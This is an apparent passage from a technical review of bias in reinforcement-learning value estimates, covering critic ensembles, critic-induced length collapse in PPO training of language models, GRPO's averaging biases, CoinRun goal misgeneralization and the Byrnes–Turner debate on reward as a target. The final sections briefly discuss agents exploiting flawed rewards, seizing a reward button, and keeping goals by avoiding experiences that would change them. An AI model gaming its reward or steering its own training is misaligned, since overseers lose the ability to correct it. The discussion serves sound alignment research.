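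Critics in the same ensemble can make the same errors for several reasons. They usually learn from the same data, so if a log records the reward at the corridor's right exit as 20 instead of 10, they will all learn 20. If a program treats reaching a time limit as the end of the task, they will all undervalue continuing. Critics with the same architecture may also generalize in the same wrong way to actions that are missing from the data. In TD3, REDQ and SAC-N, the critics also train on the same targets, so any error in a target affects all of them.

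*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) studied what happens when critics share a target. Suppose two critics value the right exit at 8 and 12. If both use the lower estimate, their target for moving right from square 2 is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and both learn that value, although the true value is 9. If each critic uses its own estimate, they learn 7.2 and 10.8. Subtracting the standard deviation of 1.8 from the average of 9 also gives 7.2, but the critics still disagree.

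Shared and independent targets give the same cautious value here in a table, but they can give different values in a network, where lowering the target for one action can raise the estimate for another through the weights they share. Shared targets already include the penalty, so the penalty can raise the other action's estimate and act as a bonus. With independent targets, the agent subtracts the spread after training the critics, which can never raise the result. Ghasemipour and colleagues proved this for very wide networks. They also simulated a simple linear case 1,000 times with small random datasets, and in 221 runs the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one action.

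The MSG algorithm gives each critic its own network and its own targets, and trains the actor on the average of the critics' estimates minus a multiple of their spread. Experiments compared independent targets with shared ones on locomotion datasets and on antmaze, where a four-legged robot has to combine parts of recorded paths to reach a goal. The two versions differed by only two lines of code.

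With four critics, shared minimum targets did as well as independent ones on locomotion. Increasing the number of critics to 64 made shared targets significantly worse on 7 of 12 datasets but did not affect independent targets. In antmaze, shared targets failed completely with either number of critics. On the two largest mazes, MSG with 64 critics scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for implicit Q-learning.

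SAC-N performs well on locomotion data when its ensemble size suits the dataset, which shows that shared targets can work there. The antmaze results are stronger evidence against relying on shared targets, because the agent has to carry value estimates across many steps in those tasks.

Training with 64 separate networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with a single critic. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried to reduce the computation with ensembles that share most of one network, but in antmaze these failed with most settings. Critics with separate networks and targets still train on the same data. When that data came only from experts, MSG could need an additional penalty like the one in conservative Q-learning, because training without examples of bad actions gives the critics little basis for distinguishing them from good ones.

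### Large critics without the minimum

Some recent agents control overestimation through the design of the network instead of pessimism. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) introduces BRO, an agent based on SAC with critics about seven times larger than usual. BRO stabilizes them with *layer normalization* (which rescales the signals inside the network), a penalty on large weights, and occasional resets of all the weights. Its target uses the average of the two critics' estimates instead of the minimum.

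BRO outperformed the leading earlier algorithms on 40 simulated control tasks. When Nauman and colleagues changed its components one at a time, the three changes that hurt performance most were shrinking the critics, training them less often, and going back to using the minimum of their estimates.

This result depended on the network design. Nauman and colleagues compared three kinds of critic, all without the minimum, on simulated dog tasks where the total reward in an episode cannot exceed 1,000.

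| Critic | Final return | Average value estimate | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRO's design | 763.5 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Another stabilized design | 73.5 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Plain network | 167 | 120,000 | 60,300,000 |

The plain network's value estimates exploded, while those of BRO's network stayed plausible. The second design's estimates also stayed moderate, but it had the lowest return, so preventing runaway overestimation is not enough for good performance.

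Later evidence is mixed. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots with many parallel simulations and critics without layer normalization. Taking the minimum of the critics' estimates generally worked better than averaging them, though they advise tuning the choice for each task. This fits the idea that regularization can replace pessimism, since they had left out the normalization that BRO relies on. But adding it slowed training without a significant gain, so layer normalization is not a universal substitute for pessimism. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) instead used the average in its TD3 agents.

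Seo and colleagues also found that two algorithms can learn different behaviour from the same reward. With a reward tuned for PPO, PPO learned a natural walk, but FastTD3 moved the robot's arms too abruptly for use on a real machine. After the researchers strengthened the penalties in the reward, FastTD3 learned a smooth walk, but PPO walked too slowly. The two algorithms differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show that value bias caused the difference.

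Pessimism remains common in new work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* teaches the minimum of two critics as the standard target for SAC, on the grounds that low estimates are less dangerous than high ones. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) proves that subtracting a large enough multiple of the uncertainty in the target prevents overestimation. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a random multiple of the critic's estimated uncertainty, a penalty meant to be just large enough to cancel the optimism.

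The case for dropping pessimism is strongest for agents that can still act and correct their mistakes. *A Tutorial* suggests that normalization and resets may replace pessimism for these agents, but adds that offline agents often need it when their data cover only some of the possible actions. Nauman and colleagues found that BRO's network also improved offline learning, but they tested it with imitation and implicit Q-learning, which already keep the agent close to its data.

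## How critic bias changes what language models learn to do

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models as well as robots and game-playing agents. A biased critic has apparently led one language model to write shorter answers, even though the reward did not depend on length.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this fits the standard reinforcement learning framework. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The episode ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. The reward is usually 0 until the episode ends, when, in mathematics, a program may give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a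 wrong one. The discount factor is usually 1, because every episode ends.

With these rewards, the true value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the model will get the problem right if it continues from there. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time, the prompt has a value of 0.4. A good idea halfway through might raise the value to 0.9, and a sign error might then lower it to 0.05. The training program receives only the final reward of 1 or 0. A critic, usually a second language model that outputs a number instead of text, has to learn the intermediate values from these final rewards, even though an answer may be thousands of tokens long.

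### How much of the critic enters the update

The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the value of the state, Q(s, a) − V(s). PPO makes a token more probable if its estimated advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The estimate usually comes from *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, defined as a weighted sum of TD errors:

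Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the later value estimates cancel and the advantage is the actual return minus V(sₜ). At λ = 0, only the first TD error remains, so the critic's estimate for the next state replaces all later rewards. Settings in between give a weighted average of multi-step returns, minus V(sₜ).

In the corridor, bootstrapping from a wrong estimate (λ = 0) reversed the direction of the average update, but using a wrong baseline (λ = 1) left the average update unchanged. Schulman and colleagues proved that the same is true of any baseline that depends only on what came before the action.

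For γ = 1, the part of the critic's error that can change the expected gradient is

(1 − λ) × [e(sₜ₊₁) + λe(sₜ₊₂) + λ²e(sₜ₊₃) + …]

where e is the estimate minus the true value, and is 0 once the answer is finished. This acts as a bonus for tokens that lead to overvalued text. With the common setting of λ = 0.95, about half of the weight falls on the next 14 tokens.

Schulman and colleagues also describe GAE as a form of potential-based shaping. The TD error is the reward after shaping with V as the potential, and λ is an extra discount on these shaped rewards. The shaping terms cancel along the answer only when λ = 1, which removes the extra discount, and in that case the critic's errors do no systematic harm.

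In practice, PPO slightly weakens the guarantee for λ = 1. It limits how far an update can change a token's probability, and the sign of the advantage determines which limit applies. A wrong baseline can therefore affect which changes PPO limits when it makes several updates from the same answers.

### A critic that undervalued unfinished answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues studied why PPO failed on problems that require long reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters, on a few dozen examples of the required format, then trained it with PPO on competition mathematics. A program scored only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter, and its accuracy fell on the AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students.

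The setup followed two common practices. It used λ = 0.95, and the critic started as a copy of a *reward model*, a network trained to score finished answers. Yuan and colleagues explain the failure as follows:

1. The reward model never learned to score unfinished answers, and it tends to give lower scores to less complete ones.
2. When it serves as the critic, the value estimate therefore rises as the model writes. There is no reward before the end, so every rise is a positive TD error.
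3. GAE adds up the TD errors that follow a token, so earlier tokens get more inflated advantages.
4. Training favours the earlier tokens, and the answers become shorter.

The third step is easy to calculate. If the estimate rises by c per token, a token with n rises ahead of it gains

c(1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹) = c(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.95, the gain is 8.0c for 10 rises, 18.5c for 50 and 19.9c for 100, and it can't exceed 20c.

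The fourth step does not follow from this alone. At λ = 1, the same critic would inflate early advantages even more, by 100c for 100 rises. But every token the model could have chosen at that point would get the same increase, so the effect would cancel on average. The error shortens answers systematically only if it favours ending over continuing.

A critic that undervalues unfinished answers can do this when λ is below 1. Suppose the model is equally likely to be right whether it ends now or writes more, and the critic's current estimate is 0.5 too low and rises by 0.001 per token. The table shows the next token's average advantage by how soon the answer ends.

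| Tokens until the end, including this one | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Ending at once replaces the low estimate with the real reward. In a longer answer the real reward comes later and gets little weight, so the advantage depends mostly on other estimates that are also too low. But the size of the underestimate matters as well as its slope. If the current estimate were less than 0.02 too low, the same rise of 0.001 per token would favour continuing.

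Yuan and colleagues identify a second problem, in the critic's training. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, in the target for a state 100 tokens earlier. The rest of the target comes from the critic's estimates, so the critic is slow to correct its initial errors.

### Two repairs and what they tested

Their algorithm, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), changes PPO in two ways. Before the main training, it trains the critic on the actual returns of answers sampled from a fixed language model. During the main training, it uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets but keeps a lower λ for the actor's advantages. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved in a single attempt, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. GRPO, a widely used alternative to PPO, has no critic.

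| Method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ settings | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

Yuan and colleagues summarize the improvement as a rise from 5.6 to 49.0. The higher figure comes from a run with twice the PPO baseline's token limit, which is listed in their results table as 48.8 for VC-PPO and 38.9 for GRPO. At the baseline's limit, the rise is from 5.6 to 41.9.

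They also varied the actor's λ while keeping the critic's at 1. The AIME score was 34.3 with λ at 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. Setting λ to 1 removes bootstrap bias from the actor's updates, but it gave the lowest score, presumably because the updates were noisier. The score also varied with the amount of pretraining. After 100 steps of the main training, it was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150.

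The experiments support some steps of the explanation better than others. Yuan and colleagues measured the values and advantages at different positions and found the predicted pattern. After they pretrained the critic, the pattern changed and the answers no longer collapsed. This is good evidence that the critic's starting point caused the failure, but it does not show that the slope of the estimates was the reason, because pretraining also taught the critic which tokens help. Yuan and colleagues inferred that inflated early advantages led to shorter answers, partly by ruling out the checker, which did not favor short answers. They also inferred that shorter answers reduced accuracy. A cleaner test would correct only the average error at each position and leave the rest of the critic unchanged.

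The evidence for the second repair is harder to interpret. The ablation table has no version without pretraining. The version that uses one λ for both the actor and the critic has the same AIME and GPQA scores as the run with the actor's λ at 1, so it may have used λ = 1 for both. In that case, the comparison shows that a lower λ helps the actor, but not that a lower λ harms the critic.

Schulman and colleagues showed that when λ is below 1, errors in the value estimates for later states bias the policy gradient computed with GAE. Yuan and colleagues argue that using any value function in GAE adds no bias, but their derivation removes only V(sₜ). Removing that term is harmless, but the multi-step returns still contain the estimates for later states.

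*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, ByteDance, keeps both repairs and adjusts the actor's λ to the length l of each answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

VAPO moves λ closer to 1 as answers get longer, so that the final reward keeps some weight, and α controls how much the actor relies on actual rewards. VAPO scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO, and beat the best earlier method without a critic by 10 points. However, it also weights tokens differently and adds extra training on correct answers, among other changes, so the total gain does not isolate the effect of critic bias.

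### Wrong values without bootstrapping

A critic trained on complete returns can still estimate values inaccurately. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, used λ = 1 for both actor and critic and found an error they call *Value Flattening*. They stopped each of 64 answers at 19 points, had the model finish it 128 to 256 times from each point, and used the share of correct endings to approximate the true value there. That share often changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's estimate hardly moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

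With λ = 1, every token in a correct answer has a target of 1, and every token in a wrong answer has a target of 0. Li and colleagues show that the critic's squared error on an answer with final reward R then splits into two parts:

average of (V − R)² = (average V − R)² + variance of V within the answer

If the critic estimates 0.2 at one point and 0.8 at another, the average squared error is 0.34 whether R is 0 or 1, compared with 0.25 if both estimates are 0.5. Flat estimates therefore fit a single answer better. Over enough answers, though, the best estimate at each point is the true probability of success, so the formula alone does not explain why the flatness lasts. Li and colleagues suggest that it also lasts because neighbouring states differ by one token and produce almost the same update, which pulls their estimates together.

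One remedy trains the critic at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through an answer, plus a fourth near the end of long answers. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6 with this method, compared with 37.6 with ordinary PPO and 39.3 with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model improved less, from 48.5 to 50.5. For the smaller model, placing the three points at random gave 36.6, no better than training at every token. Using fewer points is therefore not enough, which fits the explanation based on neighbouring states better than the one based on variance.

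*Start Classifying* (2026) reports a related problem, in which an ordinary PPO critic overestimated the chance of success for answers that were likely to fail. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.2 and the critic estimates 0.6. Again with λ = 1, a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.4 instead of 0.8, and a wrong one gets −0.6 instead of −0.2. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the average penalty for a wrong answer was 0.597 and the average reward for a correct one was 0.227.

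Training the critic to predict a probability for each of many value ranges, and using the probability-weighted average as its estimate, made the estimates more accurate. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.7. *Start Classifying* does not claim that more balanced advantages alone caused this gain.

Both critics served only as baselines, so their errors affected how well the model learned without acting like a changed reward.

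### Critics that reason before estimating

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that an ordinary critic can't do enough computation because it must produce its estimate in one pass through the network. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times for each size, to predict the success of the same fixed model. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results varied considerably between runs.

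Their *generative critic* instead writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. Its instructions include the size and recent success rate of the model it is judging, because a value depends on which model will finish the answer. A stronger model can recognize a promising solution but still misjudge whether a weaker model will complete it. GPT-5, a much more capable model, had a mean squared error of 0.129 when used as a critic without training, compared with 0.051 for the trained generative critic.

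The generative critic was also better at ranking continuations, which matters more for learning than the exact values do. It picked the better of two continuations 71% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary critic. With eight continuations, it picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing.

These improvements modestly raised the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, to 51.9, compared with 50.4 for VC-PPO and 50.2 for GRPO. Each round of training needed about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO.

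### When zero works better than an estimate

In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to operate phone apps by looking at screenshots and tapping. Some runs stopped for outside reasons, such as a system crash. In theory, the program should then use the critic's estimate in place of the rewards that would have followed, as with the time limits discussed earlier. On a set of eight tasks, the model learned faster and reached a higher final success rate when the program counted those future rewards as zero instead.

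Rewards in these tasks were never negative, so zero is a pessimistic value. Beechey and colleagues suggest that a predictable low estimate may be safer than an unreliable one. This is consistent with the time-limit experiments, where the robots and gridworld agents had more accurate critics and the cut-offs systematically hid distant rewards. Crashes probably depend less on what the agent does, so valuing them at zero may do little to favor one action over another. However, the evidence is a single small comparison and does not show whether the result would hold with a better critic.

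The critic's starting point mattered in this setting too. A randomly initialized critic made the policy collapse immediately, because it could estimate values outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Starting with an estimate of 0.1 everywhere prevented the collapse. A constant estimate produces almost no TD errors until a reward arrives, so it creates few false signals.

### More answers reduce noise but not bias

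Training on more answers at once makes the average update more reliable, but it does not remove an error that every answer shares. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, write the expected squared error of an update as

‖b‖² + V/B

where b is the bias of the gradient estimate, V is its variance for a single answer, and B is the batch size, the number of answers per update. Increasing B shrinks only the second term.

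They then compare the direction of an update with that of the true gradient. The expected cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c measures how well the method's average update is aligned with the true gradient, and ν measures its noise. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. With 64 answers per update, the similarity between the update and the true gradient is 0.50 for PPO and 0.37 for GRPO. With 4,096 answers, GRPO's similarity rises to 0.95, while PPO's rises to 0.79 and can't exceed 0.8 at any batch size.

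GRPO avoids a critic by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt and comparing each reward with the group's average. Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They set the actor's λ with VAPO's formula, which has a parameter α. When α is 0.1, the actual return has a weight of only 0.005% at the first token of a long answer, so PPO relies heavily on its critic. When α is 1.5, the weight is 51%. The table shows the batch size at which GRPO matched PPO.

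| Task | Heavy reliance on the critic (α = 0.1) | Light reliance (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | level from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | level from 256 |
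| Computer terminal tasks | not tested | level at 2,048 |

In the terminal tasks, a model ran commands on a computer for up to 64 turns. PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, but all methods were within 0.6 points of each other with batches of 2,048. One version of PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO's result with batches of 512 using about a quarter of the GPU time, 91 GPU-hours instead of 342.

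Wei and colleagues measured the bias and noise directly in the two simulated control tasks. On HalfCheetah, PPO's updates were always less well aligned with the true gradient than GRPO's, but they were less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. The version that relied most on its critic lost more alignment as training continued. The same explanation fits the language model results, but nobody measured the gradients there, and each terminal result comes from a single training run. The critics also had unusual help, since they saw reference answers or the tests used for grading, so ordinary critics might do worse.

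### Biases without a critic

According to Yang and colleagues, methods without a critic now dominate reinforcement learning for language models. These methods have no bootstrap bias, because they use complete returns. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage:

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The group average estimates the value at the prompt, before the model has written anything. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, point out that this estimate gets worse as the answer proceeds. Since GRPO uses it only as a baseline, this mainly reduces precision. For example, if a model reasons well for 900 tokens and then makes a mistake, all its tokens get the same penalty.

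Two other features of GRPO do change the average update. One is that it divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group of 16 answers has a standard deviation of 0.50 if half are correct, and 0.24 if only one is correct or only one is wrong. The division therefore doubles the differences when half the answers are correct but roughly quadruples them in the other two cases, which gives very hard and very easy problems extra weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias.

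GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. A correct answer with an advantage of 1 contributes 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but 0.001 if it has 1,000. Short correct answers therefore get more reinforcement per token, while long wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token. In the experiments of *RL in Name Only?* (2025), models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than models trained only on correct ones.

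Papers disagree about how much this matters. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that it may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, wrote longer and longer answers during training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as small in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance, but larger in GSPO, a related method. VAPO avoids the effect by giving every token in the batch the same weight.

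A model can thus learn a preference about length from the way a program averages its updates, even without a value function. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports the same averaging in several open-source versions of PPO, so a change in length after PPO training is not enough to show that the critic caused it. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the critic was responsible, because the collapse disappeared once they pretrained the critic.

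## What biased values explain about goals in new situations

Value bias can change what an agent does in the environment where it trained, whereas goal misgeneralization appears only when the environment changes. In the best-known experiments on goal misgeneralization, the critic's value estimates were badly wrong in the new environment, but a biased estimator is not needed to explain these errors.

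### A critic that valued the wall instead of the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin next to the wall at the far right. They tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

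An agent that runs to the right often touches the coin by accident, so its score is weak evidence of its aim. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels while testing their company's remedy. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moved right, running or jumping at random, got it in 55.50%. They suggest that the trained agent did slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level, the coin was behind the trained agent, which kept jumping against the right wall.

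Langosco and colleagues looked for the cause in the critic. They compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, some with the coin visible and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also measured how much different parts of the image affected the estimate, and found that the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did.

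In another test, the character could pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest values to the spot just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, even though the reward was for getting the coin itself. The actor kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, whereas an agent that followed the critic's values would have stopped there or come back after passing through.

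### Two explanations that fit the same levels

In the training levels, the coin and the wall are always together, so a critic that values closeness to the wall predicts the return exactly as well as one that values closeness to the coin. Both can have a Bellman error of zero, and more levels of the same kind would not show which is right. The network's design and the training method determine which feature the critic uses. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended objective or that offer more frequent feedback.

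Maximization bias has a different cause: it requires taking a maximum over noisy estimates, which PPO does not do when computing its critic's targets. Maximization bias also makes estimates too high in the training environment, where comparing them with actual returns can reveal the error. The CoinRun critic's estimates could have matched actual returns on every training level. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates would not reliably help, because both critics would learn from levels in which the wall predicts the reward.

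The critic's error in the new levels is still optimistic, because it predicts a reward at a wall with no coin. It resembles the extrapolation errors of offline learning, which also arise in situations missing from the data. But an offline agent uses its wrong estimates as training targets, so the errors spread to other states. The CoinRun agent had finished training before it saw a wall without a coin, so its error did not spread this way.

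Varying the training levels worked much better than adding more levels of the same kind would have. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more often in the test levels, and more randomization helped further. The difference in reward behind this change must have been small. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin misses it in 40% of the randomized levels. Over all its training levels, it then loses an average of 0.02 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.08 out of a possible 10. Without the randomized levels it would lose nothing, so pursuing the coin would earn no more reward than pursuing the wall.

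Xu's argument about small changes in reward applies to near-ties of this kind, and a small value bias might decide them in the same way. If a quirk of the estimator made the estimates for states near walls slightly too high, it could help lead the agent to the wall. This is only a possibility, since Langosco and colleagues did not compare the critic's estimates with the returns on the training levels or vary the estimator.

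Armstrong and colleagues supplied the missing information in another way. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and formed two hypotheses about the true reward: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end of the level. After a person chose the coin hypothesis, the agent trained on it in the new kind of level and got the coin 71.70% of the time. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses got it 65.42% of the time. Better value estimates from the original levels could not have supplied the single bit of information in the person's choice.

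### Why an actor need not share its critic's objective

Suppose an actor–critic agent has trained in the corridor until the actor moves right in every square and the critic's estimates rise towards the right-hand exit. Someone then removes the exit and extends the corridor by ten squares. The critic may still give the highest value to the place where the exit was, while the actor may keep moving right. Both behaviours are consistent with the training experience, because the agent could never go past the exit.

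In the CoinRun agents, the actor and the critic were separate outputs of one network. Predicting returns and choosing actions are different tasks, so the two outputs can rely on different features of the same image. After training, only the actor chooses actions, so deleting the critic would not change the agent's behaviour.

A Q-learning agent's actions can't conflict with its value estimates in this way, because it takes the action with the highest estimate. In the extended corridor, it would turn back if turning back had the highest estimate. DDPG, TD3 and SAC train their actors to choose actions with high critic estimates, but only in the states they train on, so in unfamiliar states their actors could also choose actions with lower estimates than the alternatives.

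Langosco and colleagues call the actor's objective "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", which suggests that the actor learned its goal from the critic's. But in PPO the observed rewards also reach the actor directly, so the agent could have learned to go right from the coins themselves. Langosco and colleagues also point out that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true values. Removing all bias from a critic would therefore not guarantee the intended behaviour in a new environment.

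### Telling three failures apart

Three corridor agents might all walk left from square 2 and leave with a reward of 4 when they could have had 10. The first agent's designer typed 12 instead of 4 as the reward for the left exit. The second agent has the correct rewards, but its estimator overvalues the left exit. The third agent trained in corridors where the better exit was always on the left, but in this one it is on the right.

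They behave the same way but respond differently to changes in training. The table shows what to expect if a designer makes one change, retrains the agent and tests it in the original corridor.

| Change | Mistyped reward | Biased estimator | Uniform training corridors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the reward | goes right | nothing to correct | nothing to correct |
| Remove the estimation bias but keep the reward and data | still goes left | goes right | still goes left |
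| Train with the two exits in varying positions | still prefers the mistyped exit | still prefers the overvalued exit | goes right |

In practice, a new estimator also changes how noisy the updates are and what the agent explores, so an improvement does not prove that bias was the cause. A better test is to shift the bias up and down by several known amounts and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

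Langosco and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent, a mouse in a maze, to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. The reward was 10 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, which matched what the designers wanted, so the reward didn't need correcting.

Varying the training mazes helped. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the corner and made that region larger in successive experiments. With larger regions, the mouse got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but it kept using the corner as a cue until the region was quite large. Goal misgeneralization should produce this pattern.

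A later experiment seems to point to the reward instead. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, changed the reward and kept the training mazes:

1. They trained the mouse with the ordinary reward for two thirds of its 75 million steps.
2. They showed 300 of its runs to GPT-4, a language model, which usually noticed that the cheese and the corner were impossible to tell apart.
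3. They ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese anywhere and had GPT-4 compare pairs of these runs.
4. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's preferences and used it as the reward for the remaining steps, in the original kind of maze.

The mouse then found the cheese in new mazes more often for seven of the ten region sizes tested. The new reward did not help with a region of size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner.

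The new reward contained information from mazes outside the training set, including a penalty for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. This penalty could affect the mouse only if the cheese was sometimes outside the corner in its training mazes, which explains the failure at size 1. A change of reward is evidence of misspecification only if it removes a conflict with what the designer wanted. Here the change also added information about more varied mazes, so it does not show that the original reward was misspecified.

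Neither maze experiment varied the estimator, so the results support misgeneralization, but value bias may also have contributed. A direct test would train many mice on the same mazes and reward, add different amounts of bias to their value estimates, and compare only those that perform equally well in training. If mice with more bias went to the empty corner more often, bias would be affecting which goal they learn. If bias made no difference to how often they went there, the choice would depend on something else, such as which features the network learns most easily.

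### Is the value function what the agent wants?

The disagreement between actor and critic in CoinRun is relevant to a debate in AI safety about where an agent's goals are. Steven Byrnes treats a learned value function as close to what an agent wants, while Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent without becoming what the agent pursues.

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, considers a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities) that works somewhat like a brain, in which one part proposes plans and a value function judges them. Byrnes describes TD learning as the process that sculpts this agent's desires. For example, a person who enjoys a new activity will want to do it again, whereas learning the capital of Uganda changes what the person knows but not what they want.

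On this view, an agent's goals can go wrong in two ways. In goal misgeneralization, the agent's desires fail to update. In specification gaming, they do update, but the reward is flawed and the agent learns to exploit the flaws. Byrnes sees no easy compromise, because more training brings the desires closer to a flawed reward, while less training leaves them dependent on what the agent happened to learn first.

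A biased estimator fits neither description, because the desires do update and the reward may be correct, but the updates lead to the wrong values. Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* gives a definition that does cover it. An agent is "inner aligned" if its value function agrees with the reward that its plans eventually bring, and goal misgeneralization is another name for failures of inner alignment. This definition is broader than Langosco and colleagues' and would include the agent that wandered forever instead of taking the exit, even though its environment never changed.

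*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) is about policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which reward is a number that determines how training changes the network. The network need not represent reward at all. Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led the robot to put the trash away. Those computations did not include thoughts about the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to seize it.

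One objection is that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward, and so should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in the training tasks is always the only red object, training favours agents for reaching red objects just as strongly as for earning reward. The CoinRun agents were selected in the same way for reaching the end of the level.

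Turner accepts that some algorithms do make reward the target. Value iteration repeatedly calculates each state's value from the values of its neighbours until the values stop changing. The value of any large reward within reach spreads back to the agent's current state, and the agent pursues the reward. But Turner argues that guaranteeing this requires far more exploration than an agent in the real world could survive. The writer gwern, however, argues that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, an argument cited in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to Turner. Turner's essay leaves open how its argument applies to language models, which have already learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins.

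Byrnes and Turner agree on more than their differing slogans would lead readers to expect. Turner's essay quotes an earlier remark by Byrnes that even experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if agents made plans to maximize future reward, and adds that many experts really believe they do. Both also stress that an agent can keep its present goals by avoiding experiences that would change them. Byrnes gives the example of never smoking for fear of getting addicted, which he calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". Like the hot stove effect, this preserves a low estimate, but the person does it on purpose and is better off for it. A mismatch between the value function and the reward is therefore not always a problem.

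The CoinRun results are more relevant to where an agent's goals are stored. *Human preferences as RL critic values* suggests that the critic may largely govern human behaviour. If the same were true of a brain-like AGI, people could inspect and edit its goals in one place. A reply to the paper objects that someone who has never taken heroin might find it highly rewarding, and that the habit of avoiding it is stored in the actor. The permeable wall is an experimental case of the same kind, since predictions of the agent's behaviour based on its critic would have been wrong all 114 times.

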